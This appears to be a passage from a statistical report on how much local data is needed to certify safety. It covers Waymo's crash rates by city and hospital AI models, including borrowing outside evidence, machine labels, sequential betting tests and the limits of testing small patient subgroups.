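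### Atlanta

Waymo (2026) published its first safety analysis of Atlanta in June, covering 5.4 million miles through March. Its cars had 94% fewer crashes in which an airbag opened, and 86% fewer crashes with any injury, than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Both differences were statistically significant. The cars had no crashes with a serious or fatal injury, while human drivers would have had about 1.2 over the same distance.

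The first two results are firm, but the third is not. Based on the rates in Waymo's data for that period, human drivers would have had about 36 injury crashes and 16 airbag crashes over the same distance. Waymo's cars had 5 and 1, and chance is very unlikely to explain differences that large. Waymo's cars had no serious crashes, but human drivers would have had only about 1.2. If Waymo's cars had serious crashes exactly as often as human drivers, the probability of seeing none in that distance would be e^(−1.2), or about 30%.

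The upper confidence bound on the serious-crash rate is 3.0 crashes in 5.4 million miles, about 2.5 times the 1.2 that human drivers would have had. To bring the bound down to the human rate, the cars would have to drive about 13.5 million miles without a serious crash, the distance in which human drivers would have 3.0. On this evidence alone, nobody could rule out that Waymo's cars had serious crashes at twice the human rate, although the steep fall in milder crashes makes that hard to believe.

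By the end of June the cars had driven 8.6 million miles in Atlanta, still without a serious crash. Human drivers would have had about 1.9 serious crashes over that distance. The probability of having none at the human rate had therefore fallen to 15%, and the upper bound on the cars' crash rate had fallen to 1.6 times the human rate. At the spring's pace, the cars would have reached the required distance in Atlanta in November.

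The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces the report that Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, after a crash in October. A speeding car hit an SUV and then a Waymo that had stopped to let it pass, and two people in the speeding car alleged serious injuries. Waymo counts every crash in which its car makes contact, whoever caused it. If the police report confirms a serious injury, this will be Atlanta's first serious-injury crash, and the distance needed will rise from about 13.6 million miles to 21.6 million.

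### Results in five cities

Waymo's data now cover five metropolitan areas. The crash counts below are calculated from its published rates and percentages, and the upper bounds are calculated using the same method as for Atlanta.

| City | Million miles to June 2026 | Serious crashes at the human rate | Waymo's serious crashes | Upper bound (human rate = 1) | Crashes with any injury, compared with human drivers |
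|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 9.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 71% fewer |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 33 | 2 | 0.19 | 90% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 10 | 0 | 0.30 | 65% fewer |
| Austin | 21.1 | 3.6 | 0 | 0.84 | 84% fewer |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 1.9 | 0 | 1.6 | 87% fewer |
| All five | 271.3 | 58 | 3 | 0.13 | 82% fewer |

Each city has enough crashes on its own to show whether Waymo's rate of crashes with any injury is below the human rate. For crashes with serious injuries, the three cities with the most miles also have enough data. Austin is borderline because its upper bound is below the human rate in this analysis, but Waymo's two-sided intervals would require slightly more miles.

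A single crash changes the bound much less where the mileage is high. ABC7 San Francisco's *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California* (2026) reports a July crash in Los Angeles. Waymo says a car struck a pedestrian, swerved into the opposite lane and hit the Waymo. If the data had included that crash, the Los Angeles bound would have risen from 0.30 to 0.47, still well below the human rate. In Atlanta, one crash would have returned the bound to 2.5.

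Deaths are even rarer. At the spring's pace, Atlanta alone would need about two decades to accumulate RAND's 275 million miles, so any early answer has to come from pooling cities. But a pooled result is weak evidence about the smallest city in it. More than half of the 58 serious crashes in the table's human benchmark come from San Francisco. If Waymo's cars had done no better than human drivers in Atlanta, the reduction across all five cities would have been 92% instead of 95%. Applying the pooled figure to Atlanta means assuming that its roads are like those in the other cities. The large drop in milder crashes there supports that assumption but cannot prove it for the most serious ones.

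### The insurers' study

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers, made its own comparison in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). It used crashes from July 2021 to December 2024, by which time Waymo's driverless cars had covered only about 50 million miles.

| City | Waymo's million miles | Waymo's crashes | Waymo's crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Difference |
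|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% fewer |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% fewer |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 4% more |
| All four | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% fewer |

Waymo's crash rate in Austin was slightly above the human rate, but it is based on too few crashes to show which is safer. Waymo had 2 crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had 1.9. The 95% interval runs from 87% fewer crashes than human drivers to nearly four times as many. With one fewer crash, the result would have been "48% fewer". San Francisco's figure is more precise, but its interval still runs from 4% to 58% fewer crashes.

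These are crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Teoh and colleagues chose that category because companies and human drivers report crashes differently. Until June 2025, federal rules made companies report any physical contact, however slight, while human drivers fail to report more than half of all crashes and about a third of those with injuries. The researchers therefore read the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police about each one. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for only 22%.

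The result depends on the researchers' judgement of which crashes were worth reporting. They classed 39 of Waymo's 64 crashes as "maybe". Leaving those out would change the result from 68% fewer crashes to 88% fewer, so including them was the cautious choice. However, police had some involvement in 16% of the crashes that the researchers judged not worth reporting.

### What is the human rate?

The two sets of figures differ partly because they cover different years and kinds of crash. Waymo's data run 18 months longer and focus on crashes with injuries or airbag deployments, whereas most of the crashes in the IIHS study injured nobody. But the figures also differ for injury crashes alone. Teoh and colleagues' data show a larger reduction in Phoenix (82%) than in San Francisco (76%), while Waymo's latest figures show a larger reduction in San Francisco (90%) than in Phoenix (71%).

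Much of this comes from differences in the human crash rates used for comparison. For Phoenix, Teoh and colleagues put the human rate at 1.36 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo puts it at 1.95. Waymo assumes that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, and the same correction would raise Teoh and colleagues' figure to 2.0, which accounts for the whole difference. For San Francisco, the figures are 1.28 and 6.71, and the correction would raise the first only to 1.9. The remaining gap is probably due to geography, because Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, and dense districts have more crashes.

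Waymo's method comes closer to estimating how human drivers would have done on the same trips, which is what a city would want to know. It also changes the human benchmark over time. Between the March and June data, the benchmark fell from 0.44 to 0.39 serious crashes per million miles in San Francisco and from 0.12 to 0.10 in Phoenix. Waymo drove another 11.6 million miles in Phoenix in those months, but the number of serious crashes expected at the human rate over its total mileage there did not rise.

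The required distance also depends on what is counted. RAND's benchmark is 1.09 people killed per 100 million miles on all roads. Teoh and colleagues leave out freeways and count each vehicle in a fatal crash, which gives about 2.2 vehicles per 100 million miles. With that benchmark, 136 million miles without a fatal crash would be enough, half of RAND's distance. The count for driverless cars has to use the same unit as the benchmark. The average US crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so comparing Waymo's crashed vehicles with the number of human crashes would make Waymo look almost twice as bad as it is.

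The result also depends on which human drivers the cars are compared with. The average includes people who are drunk or looking at a phone, and many who drive older cars. Beating that average shows an improvement on present conditions, but not that the cars drive as well as a careful person could. Waymo cites an insurance study of 25 million miles in which its cars had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models, so limiting the comparison to newer cars made little difference.

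Empty cars are a further complication, because fewer people can be injured when one crashes. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars drive nearly half their California miles without a passenger. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 crashes involved an empty Waymo, and 81% of those injured nobody, compared with 55% when the car was occupied. Empty cars can explain only part of the reduction in injuries, because airbags open whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes that set them off fell by the same 82%.

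### Who supplies the evidence, and when

Waymo supplies both the crash counts and the mileage used to calculate its crash rate. It must report crashes to NHTSA, which can investigate if the reports look inconsistent, but no national rule requires it to report mileage. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), the company's peer-reviewed account of its method, uses Waymo's own mileage figures, and the IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues took its mileage from that paper. The IIHS study is therefore an independent check on how to classify crashes, but not on the distance driven. If the mileage were 10% too high, every crash rate in both analyses would be about 9% too low.

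Crash rates are not available for other companies. Teoh and colleagues found 50 reportable crashes involving cars from Cruise, a rival that stopped driverless operation in 2023, and 10 involving Zoox. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out that these cars' crash rates can't be calculated without mileage.

Waymo's figures also fall short of certifying the version that passengers currently ride in, because they pool data from all its software and hardware releases. Waymo says it pools them because splitting the miles by release would reduce statistical power.

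The local evidence also comes after the public has started riding. Waymo decides whether a release is ready using what it calls a safety case, a structured argument that draws on tests and simulations. It later uses the crash data to check that decision. Waymo opened its service to everyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa in October 2026 (Waymo, 2026). Hundreds of thousands of people had already ridden there that year, but none of the three cities is in the safety analysis.

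If Tampa's crash rates are similar to Atlanta's, a million miles would probably be enough to show that Waymo has fewer injury crashes than human drivers, since humans would have between six and seven in that distance and Waymo about one. Showing the same for serious-injury crashes would take more than 13 million miles, even if Waymo had none.

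## Can the required sample be made smaller?

A hospital needs 2,995 admissions without a harm to rule out a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. Five methods are meant to reduce the number of local cases needed or the work of checking them. Each relies on an extra assumption, which is sometimes what the local test was meant to check.

### Borrowing evidence from other sites

Suppose the vendor's hospitals have recorded 2,000 admissions without a harm. A Bayesian analysis can count them towards the local test. It starts from a prior, a probability distribution describing beliefs about the harm rate before the local test, and updates it with local data.

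A common way to build the prior is the power prior, which Chen, Santos and colleagues (2026) review in *From priors to performance*. The analyst raises the likelihood of the outside data (their probability at each possible harm rate *p*) to a power between 0 and 1. For 2,000 harm-free admissions, the likelihood is (1 − *p*)²⁰⁰⁰. A power of 0.5 turns this into (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰, the likelihood of 1,000 harm-free local admissions. If the hospital had no strong belief before seeing any data, it now needs about 1,995 admissions of its own.

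| Power applied to the 2,000 outside cases | Local cases they count as | Local cases still needed | Time at 10,000 admissions a year | Chance of passing if the true local rate is 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2,995 | 16 weeks | 5% |
| 0.1 | 200 | 2,795 | 15 weeks | 6% |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 1,995 | 10 weeks | 14% |
| 1 | 2,000 | 995 | 5 weeks | 37% |

A hospital at the limit should pass at most one time in twenty, but the last column shows that with half-weight borrowing it passes about one time in seven. If the hospitals are alike, good results elsewhere make such a hospital less likely, and a Bayesian could defend borrowing on that basis, but the managers doubt that the hospitals are alike.

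Kopp-Schneider, Calderazzo and Wiesenfarth (2019) prove in *Power gains by using external information in clinical trials* that no method of discounting the outside data avoids this trade-off. The outside results are fixed before the local test begins, so any rule for combining the two sets of data amounts to a rule about the local data alone, such as "pass after 1,995 admissions without a harm". For a test of a single rate, statisticians know the most powerful rule at each error level, and borrowing can't produce a more powerful one. In the paper's example, researchers test a cancer drug on 40 children and want to use results from adults. To show that more than 20% of children respond, they need 13 responders. If they accept 12 because of the adult data, the chance of approving a drug that works in only 20% of children rises from 4% to 9%.

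Calderazzo, Wiesenfarth and colleagues (2025), in *Principled type I error rate inflation in two-arm clinical trial designs*, accept some extra error in exchange for borrowing outside evidence, and propose a cap on it. A hospital willing to accept a 10% error rate instead of 5% would need 2,302 harm-free admissions. It could accept the higher rate without borrowing anything, but the outside evidence may be a good reason to do so.

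The analyst can also estimate the discount from the data. In a hierarchical model, each hospital's harm rate is a draw from a common distribution. The analyst estimates how much the rates vary between hospitals and moves each hospital's estimate towards the average, moving it further when the rates vary less. Three vendor hospitals are too few to estimate this variation well, so the result depends heavily on what the analyst assumed about it beforehand. Chen and colleagues say this assumption deserves the most attention.

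Local data without harms hardly help to set the discount. A hospital with a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 would have no harms in its first 500 admissions 61% of the time, and its results would then appear to match those of the 2,000 admissions elsewhere perfectly.

Reznik (2026), in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, derives a formula for the discount that gives the best predictions on average. If *N*₀ is the number of outside cases and *E* the number of local cases they should count as, then

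1/*E* = 1/*N*₀ + 2*D*/*d*

Here *d* is the number of quantities the model estimates, and *D* is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the outcomes in the two populations differ. If they don't differ at all, each outside case is worth as much as a local one. If they do, the outside data are worth at most *d*/(2*D*) local cases, however many outside cases there are. For an outcome that occurs in 45% of cases elsewhere and 50% locally, this limit is about 100 cases. If the outside rate is 30%, the limit is about 6.

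Reznik suggests estimating *D* from the differences among earlier studies, and shows that a rough estimate is good enough for prediction. But those differences apply to the new hospital only if it resembles the old ones. The formula also minimises average prediction error, which doesn't ensure that an upper bound on harm is high enough. Discounting the earlier data doesn't correct a misleading result either. According to a poster from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), these methods reduce the weight of the earlier data but keep the same estimated effect.

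The FDA's draft guidance *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2026) would nevertheless allow borrowing in drug trials. Ji (2026) writes in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* that companies will have to justify their priors and work out in advance how their designs would perform.

A more cautious approach uses outside evidence to plan the test but not to analyse the results. Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models*, do this for the model that predicts which COVID-19 patients will deteriorate in hospital. They imagine validating the model in London, with results already available from 70,349 patients in eight other British regions. Their method uses those results to draw a set of plausible values for London's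 event rate and the model's performance there, then simulates a validation study and records how precise its results are. Repeating this thousands of times shows how many patients the London study needs.

The standard calculation by Riley and colleagues gives 1,056 patients. The Bayesian version gives 1,064 for the same average precision, and 1,181 if London wants a 90% chance of reaching its targets. Using a prior therefore doesn't reduce the sample by itself, but dropping the target for the calibration slope reduces it to 522. Sadatsafavi and colleagues think this is reasonable if London mainly wants to know whether the model is worth using, because the expected gain in net benefit from increasing the sample from 522 to 1,181 is only 8.8%.

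Because the final analysis uses only London's patients, a bad prior can make the study too small but can't bias its result. The planning still assumes that London is a random draw from the same family of regions. Sadatsafavi and colleagues are uneasy about discarding the prior after planning, because the other regions' information about the event rate alone is equivalent to a sample of 281 patients.

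### Counting milder events

A hospital can also count an event that is more common than serious harm. Suppose that at other hospitals there are 20 late sepsis alerts for every patient who is seriously harmed. The local hospital counts late alerts, calculates an upper bound on their rate, and divides by 20. With 10 late alerts in 1,000 admissions, the bound is 1.7% for late alerts and therefore 0.085% for serious harm, which is below 1 in 1,000. This requires a third of the usual number of admissions.

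The calculation assumes that the ratio of 20 to 1 also holds locally. If there are only five late alerts for each serious harm, the same data give a bound of 0.34%, more than three times the limit. The ratio also has a margin of error, because it comes from a count of rare harms.

Maternity care shows how much such a ratio can vary. Most hospitals have too few deaths in childbirth to judge the quality of care from deaths alone, so researchers also count near misses, women who nearly died of a complication but survived. *Severe maternal morbidity and near misses in tertiary hospitals, Kelantan, Malaysia* reports 47 near misses and 2 deaths at two hospitals, or 23.5 near misses per death. It cites ratios of 3.3 to 8.6 from Brazil, India, Nepal and Iraq, and of 1.5 to 2.5 from Nigeria, Tanzania, Ghana and Pakistan. The Malaysian ratio is very uncertain because it is based on only two deaths,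 but even with seven deaths it would have been almost 7, far above the ratios from the last four countries.

The ratio falls when care is worse, because a larger share of dangerously ill women die. A hospital that applied the Malaysian ratio where the true ratio was 2 would underestimate deaths by a factor of about 12. The method therefore underestimates deaths where patients are at greatest risk.

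Hospitals also differ in how many near misses they can detect. The World Health Organization's criteria include laboratory results and the transfusion of at least five units of blood, which some hospitals can't provide. In *Maternal mortality*, Heitkamp, Meulenbroek and colleagues (2021) reviewed 69 studies from 26 middle-income countries. Around half of the studies recommended changing the criteria to avoid missing cases. A hospital with a poor laboratory could record few near misses and look safe. Adapting the criteria locally makes a hospital's count more useful to it, but makes ratios from elsewhere harder to apply.

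Milder events still help find problems early. A rise in late alerts, for example, is a reason to investigate even if nobody knows the ratio.

### Over-sampling difficult cases

Sometimes a hospital has plenty of admissions but too few clinicians to review the charts. It can then review more charts from the patients it considers most at risk and correct for the imbalance. If admission *i* had probability *πᵢ* of entering the review, and *yᵢ* is 1 for a harm and 0 otherwise, the estimated harm rate among *N* admissions is

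(1/*N*) × Σ *yᵢ*/*πᵢ*

where the sum covers only the reviewed charts. A harm found in a group from which the hospital reviewed one chart in 19 counts as 19 harms.

Suppose 500 of a year's 10,000 admissions involve patients with weakened immune systems, and 10 of those admissions result in harm. The other 9,500 admissions include 2 harms. Clinicians have time to review 1,000 charts. If they review all 500 high-risk charts and a random 500 of the rest, their estimate of the year's total harms has a standard error of about 6. A simple random sample of 1,000 charts would have a standard error of about 10, and clinicians would need to review 2,500 random charts to bring it down to 6.

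That gain depends on guessing correctly where the harms are. If neither review finds a harm, the enriched review supports a weaker certificate than the random one. After 1,000 random charts without a harm, the hospital can say with 95% confidence that the year's admissions included at most 28 harms. After the enriched review, it can say only that they included at most 55, because clinicians read just 500 of the 9,500 ordinary charts. An unforeseen harm, such as a model misreading temperatures from one make of thermometer, would probably occur mostly among those ordinary patients.

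The estimator also needs known sampling probabilities. If doctors pick cases they remember as difficult, nobody knows how many other patients each case represents. Such cases can show that a system fails, but not how often.

*The Challenge Dataset* (Sanayei, Abdalla and colleagues, 2022) tested four chest X-ray models on 410 local images for Trillium Health Partners, a hospital group near Toronto. One was a commercial model that the hospital group was considering using to sort X-rays so that radiologists saw abnormal ones first. The other three were trained on public data. Of the 410 images, 250 were the most recent X-rays in the database, and the researchers hand-picked the other 160 because a model might get them wrong.

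On the 250 recent images, the commercial model's sensitivity was 75.2%, which is 20.7 percentage points below the 95.9% its developer reported. Its specificity fell from 93.4% to 82.9%. Even the top of the 95% interval for sensitivity, 82.4%, was far below the developer's figure. Over-sampling did not cause this result, because these images come from the part of the collection that the researchers hadn't enriched.

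The hand-picked images showed where the model failed. Its sensitivity was only 50% to 52.5% for critical findings, unusual findings and images with a single abnormality. All four models missed an obvious case of pneumomediastinum (air trapped in the middle of the chest), which can signal a surgical emergency. That one image was enough reason to run more tests or change the plan.

These figures don't give a rate of harm at Trillium. The researchers found many of the difficult cases with search terms such as "bullet" and "foreign body", so the cases have no known sampling probabilities. The categories are also small. With 20 unusual images, half of them detected, the 95% interval for sensitivity runs from 27% to 73%. Sanayei and colleagues say that the method can't replace larger validation studies and that no list of difficult cases can be complete. But the method takes little effort. The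 410 images were about 1% of the site's annual total, and radiologists could have collected more than 80% of them in six months of ordinary work.

### Adding machine labels to human ones

Having a machine label most of the charts also saves clinicians' time, but its labels may be systematically wrong. In *Prediction-Powered Inference*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) use a small set of human labels to measure the machine's error and subtract it.

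Suppose clinicians label *n* charts and the machine labels those charts plus another *N*. With *Y* for the clinician's label and *f* for the machine's, each 1 for a harm and 0 otherwise, the estimated harm rate is

(average of *f* over the *N* charts) − (average of *f* − *Y* over the *n* charts)

The second term corrects the first. If the machine reports two harms too many per hundred charts, the correction removes two per hundred on average. The 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus

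1.96 × √(*σ*²(*f* − *Y*)/*n* + *σ*²(*f*)/*N*)

where *σ*² is the variance of the quantity in brackets. When *N* is large, the width depends mostly on how much the machine's errors vary.

Combining human labels with machine labels works well for common events. Suppose 20% of patients receive antibiotics late, and the machine labels 95% of charts correctly, with equal numbers of false positives and false negatives. With 500 human labels alone, the margin of error is 3.5 percentage points. Adding 10,000 machine labels reduces it to 2.1 points, which would otherwise take about 1,380 human labels.

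Machine labels are much less useful when the harm is rare. If the machine never flags an admission, *f* is always 0, so *f* − *Y* varies exactly as much as *Y* and the machine labels do not narrow the interval. False alarms can widen it. If the harm rate is 1 in 1,000, and the machine catches half the harms but wrongly flags 1% of harmless admissions, the interval is about three times as wide as with human labels alone.

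*PPI++* (2023) prevents most of that damage by choosing a weight, *λ*, to give the machine. With *λ* = 0, the estimate uses only human labels. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate stays unbiased at any fixed weight, even if the machine is biased. But even the best weight can't add information that the machine lacks, so in the example just given it would save about 2% of the human labels. A machine that caught every harm but still flagged 1% of harmless admissions would save only 9%, because false alarms would outnumber harms by ten to one.

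The formula also fails when neither the clinicians nor the machine find any harm. Every variance in it is then zero, so the interval runs from 0 to 0. The formula relies on a normal approximation, which doesn't hold with so few events. For a machine that might miss harms, the rule of three still applies to the human labels. If clinicians check 500 charts that the machine has cleared and find no harm, the rate of missed harms among cleared charts could still be as high as 0.6%. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995 human checks without a harm, as many as before.

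*Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Brawand, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) combines machine labels with unequal sampling. The method collects more human labels where the machine's predictions are uncertain, and weights the results to keep the estimate unbiased. This should reduce the number of human labels needed when the machine's predictions are uncertain in the cases it gets wrong. If the machine misses a type of harm with high confidence, the method will send few of those cases for human labelling.

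The human-labelled charts must also come from the same population as the rest, unless the analyst can model the difference. Checking the machine at the vendor's hospitals and then using it to label local charts would bring back the original problem, because the machine may mislabel charts from doctors whose notes it hasn't processed before.

### Testing during a limited rollout

A hospital could also switch the model on in one ward, check the results as they arrive, and stop once they are clear. With ordinary tests, repeated checks reduce the actual confidence below the stated level, as does extending a test after each harm. For example, if the hospital passes the model after 2,995 admissions with no harm, 4,742 with one or 6,294 with two, whichever comes first, a model with a true harm rate of 1 in 1,000 passes 9.4% of the time instead of 5%. If the hospital kept adding extensions forever,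 a model at exactly that rate would eventually pass.

Anytime-valid methods solve this by treating the test as a series of bets. The hospital starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets against the claim that the harm rate is at least 1 in 1,000. After each admission, it multiplies its money by the probability of the outcome at some lower harm rate, divided by the probability at 1 in 1,000. If the lower rate is 1 in 10,000, an admission without harm multiplies the money by about 1.0009, and an admission with harm divides it by ten.

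If the harm rate is 1 in 1,000 or more, these bets don't make money on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the money ever reaches 20 units is then at most 1 in 20. The hospital can therefore check the results after every admission, and stop or continue for any reason, without raising the error rate above 5%.

This freedom requires some extra admissions. The money reaches 20 after 3,327 admissions without a harm, compared with 2,995 in a test of fixed length. If one harm occurs, it takes 5,884 admissions, compared with 4,742 for a test that allowed one harm from the start. Betting on a rate of zero would reduce the 3,327 admissions to 2,995, but a single harm would then lose all the money.

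Betting shortens the test most when the model is dangerous. The hospital can run a second series of bets against the claim that the harm rate is at most 1 in 1,000, with an alternative of 1 in 100. It would reach 20 units and stop the model if two harms occurred within about 180 admissions, or three within about 435. A model with a true rate of 1 in 100 would cause about three harms in 300 admissions, so the hospital would probably stop it within a few hundred. In a fixed test of 2,995 admissions, the same model would cause about 30 harms.

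The guarantee holds only if the chance of harm in the next admission, given everything so far, stays on the side of the limit that the hospital is betting against. A model could be safe for months and then become dangerous after a change in the data feed, and the money won in the safe months wouldn't show that it was safe later. If staff take a month to recognise a harm, recent admissions look safer than they are, so the hospital should count an admission only once its outcome is known. And if the first ward has unusually experienced nurses, its results are weak evidence about the next ward.

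Patients in the rollout bear the risk while the hospital gathers this evidence. A model right at the limit of 1 in 1,000 would harm about three patients in 2,995 admissions, on average. The hospital can reduce the danger by first running the model with its scores hidden from staff, as Mass General Brigham did, and then having clinicians check every patient independently. But these precautions also hide any harm caused by staff relying on the model, so the hospital can measure that harm only by eventually exposing some patients to it.

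## What can a local test say about smaller groups within the population?

A certificate for a whole hospital limits only the average harm rate, so the rate in a small group can be much higher. Suppose 5% of the 10,000 patients a hospital admits each year need an interpreter, and the sepsis model fails them five times as often as the rest because staff record their symptoms later. If the harm rate is 1 in 200 for these 500 patients and 1 in 1,000 for the other 9,500, the hospital would average 2.5 harms a year in the small group and 9.5 among everyone else, or 12 in all. If the small group had the same rate as the rest, the average would be 10, and the hospital would still see 12 or more harms in about three years out of ten by chance.

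If a group makes up a share *s* of patients and has *k* times the harm rate of the rest, the overall rate is the rate of the rest multiplied by 1 + *s*(*k* − 1), which is 1.2 in this example. With 12 harms in 10,000 admissions, the upper confidence bound is 0.19%. This is below the sample certificate's limit of 1 in 500, or 0.2%, so the hospital could issue the certificate. It would be correct about the overall rate, but patients who need an interpreter would face a harm rate two and a half times the certified limit.

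### Why dividing the data weakens the test

The hospital would learn little from testing the 500 patients separately. Even if their harm rate is 1 in 200, there is an 8% chance that none of them is harmed in a year. To certify a rate below 1 in 500 for this group, the hospital would need three years without any harm. A comparison with the other patients would detect the fivefold difference only about 38% of the time. Unlimited data on the other patients would raise that only to 46%, because most of the uncertainty comes from the small group.

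Combining characteristics makes the groups smaller still. Four age bands, two sexes, five ethnic groups and two language groups give 80 combinations, averaging 125 admissions a year each. If a group of 125 has no harms, the upper bound on its harm rate is 2.4%, twelve times the limit in the certificate. In *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024) count 2,592 groups that a European audit might have to cover, based on only six characteristics, not including age.

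Some groups are too small for any result to count as evidence of a problem. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates this limit for groups of different sizes. The first Epic model missed two thirds of sepsis cases at Michigan. If it had missed every case in a group with only seven, the result would still not meet the usual 5% significance threshold, because a model that misses two thirds of cases would miss all seven by chance 6% of the time.

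### False alarms and the cost of preventing them

Testing many groups also produces gaps that are due to chance. If the model worked equally well for all 80 groups and the hospital tested each one at the 5% level, it should expect about four false alarms. The chance of at least one would be 98% if the tests were independent.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. With 80 groups, this would cut the power of a single comparison from 80% to 27%, and restoring it would take 2.3 times as many patients. The hospital would also need about 3,700 admissions without a harm in each group, instead of 1,497, to be 95% confident that none of 80 separate certificates is wrong.

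The hospital can avoid this correction by making a single claim, that every group meets the limit, and making it only if every group passes its own test. If any group is unsafe, this rule prevents the claim at least 95% of the time, however many groups there are. But each added group makes a safe system less likely to pass, and the smallest group determines how long the test takes.

A milder correction, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, allows some false alarms but limits their average share among the groups flagged. It orders the groups from the strongest evidence to the weakest and applies a less strict standard to each group down the list. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) used it in simulations with 1,000 cases divided among 26 groups, about 38 in each. Half the groups had a gap exactly at the tolerated limit, and half had a gap twice as large. A method designed to certify violations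 flagged only 19% of the groups that were over the limit, and 4% of its flags were false. A more sensitive screening method flagged 58% of them, and 16% of its flags were false.

The screening method did much worse when no group was over the limit. When every group was exactly at the limit, it flagged at least one group in 90% of simulated audits, compared with 5% for the certifying method. Even with no gaps, it flagged at least one in 30%. A hospital therefore could not treat a flag as a finding that a group is over the limit. It could reasonably use flags to decide which charts to read next, since an unnecessary review is a minor burden compared with missing a harm that may be fatal.

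### How small are the groups in practice?

Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, tested an audit procedure on simulated patients so they knew which gaps were real. They generated 12,000 patients for each of 16 diseases and divided them by 15 characteristics, such as income, race and insurance, and by three combinations of these. They measured gaps with the equalised odds difference. For two groups, this is the difference in the share of ill patients the model catches or the difference in the share of healthy patients it wrongly flags, whichever is larger.

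The divisions produced 78 groups. The median group had 308 patients available for testing, and the smallest, uninsured Black patients, had 30. Roy and colleagues calculate that detecting a gap of 5 percentage points with 80% power requires roughly 8,000 patients per group. None of the 78 groups was close to that size.

That figure needs care because two columns in the paper's power table disagree. One gives the chance of detecting a 5-point gap, estimated by simulation. The other uses a formula to give the "minimum detectable" gap, which the paper defines elsewhere as the gap a test would detect with 80% power. The last column below shows what that gap would be if the simulated figures are right.

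| Patients per group | Simulated chance of detecting a 5-point gap | Stated minimum detectable gap | Minimum gap implied by the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 15% | 4.6 points | 15 points |
| 2,000 | 26% | 3.2 points | 11 points |
| 4,000 | 45% | 2.3 points | 7.6 points |
| 8,000 | 73% | 1.6 points | 5.4 points |
| 12,000 | 88% | 1.3 points | 4.5 points |

The two figures for 1,000 patients are inconsistent, because a sample that detects a 4.6-point gap 80% of the time should detect a 5-point gap at least that often, not 15% of the time. The simulation probably counted only ill patients when comparing how many the model caught, while the formula counted everyone. The simulated column is the safer guide, but even 8,000 patients give only 73% power there, and reaching 80% would take about 9,500.

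For each characteristic, Roy and colleagues also calculate a separate detectable gap from the number of ill patients in its smallest group. The average gap between age groups was 11 points and was not significant for any disease, but the smallest age group had only about 30 ill patients, so the detectable gap was 33 points. Roy and colleagues rightly say that the lack of a significant result is not evidence that the model treats age groups alike. The detectable gaps are still rough. The average gap for disability was 9.5 points, well below the detectable gap of 17, but it was significant for all 16 diseases, probably because the significance tests pooled three simulated sets of patients.

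The largest gap, 70 points, was between combinations of race and insurance. The smallest of those 14 groups had about three ill patients, so its detection rate would change by about 33 points if the model detected one more or one fewer. The largest difference among so many small groups will be large even if the model is fair. Roy and colleagues had not planned to test the combinations and don't present these gaps as findings.

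The same difficulty arises in much larger, real data sets. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (Adu Bonsu, 2026) compares two models that predict death in hospital, using 50,650 intensive-care admissions. Of 156 groups, 57 had enough patients for an adequately powered comparison. These 57 included 75% of the groups defined by one characteristic, 31% of those defined by two and none of those defined by three.

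These percentages are about whether the two models rank patients equally well within a group, so they don't show how many groups would be large enough to test for harm. Detecting a rare harm would usually take more patients. Small-group results in the study were also unstable. The ranking of groups in one part of the data had almost no correlation (0.03) with the size of the models' disagreement in another part. In simulations with 25 patients and no real difference between the models, the detection procedure still reported a difference 61% of the time.

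### What to do about groups that are too small

If the hospital names a few priority groups in advance, the correction adds fewer admissions to each test. With five groups instead of 80, each certificate takes about 2,300 harm-free admissions instead of 3,700. The hospital should pick groups in which it has some reason to expect failure, and pick the measure at the same time. Roy and colleagues recommend the share of missed cases for sepsis alerts, but calibration for a mortality score that doctors use in end-of-life care decisions. The harm may fall on a group nobody named, but the hospital can still screen the other groups, as long as it confirms any gap on new patients.

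Collecting extra cases from the priority groups helps when chart review limits the sample size, but not when there are too few patients. At 500 admissions a year, collecting 2,300 would take more than four and a half years, so the hospital would have to pool data with other hospitals and assume that their patients are similar to its own.

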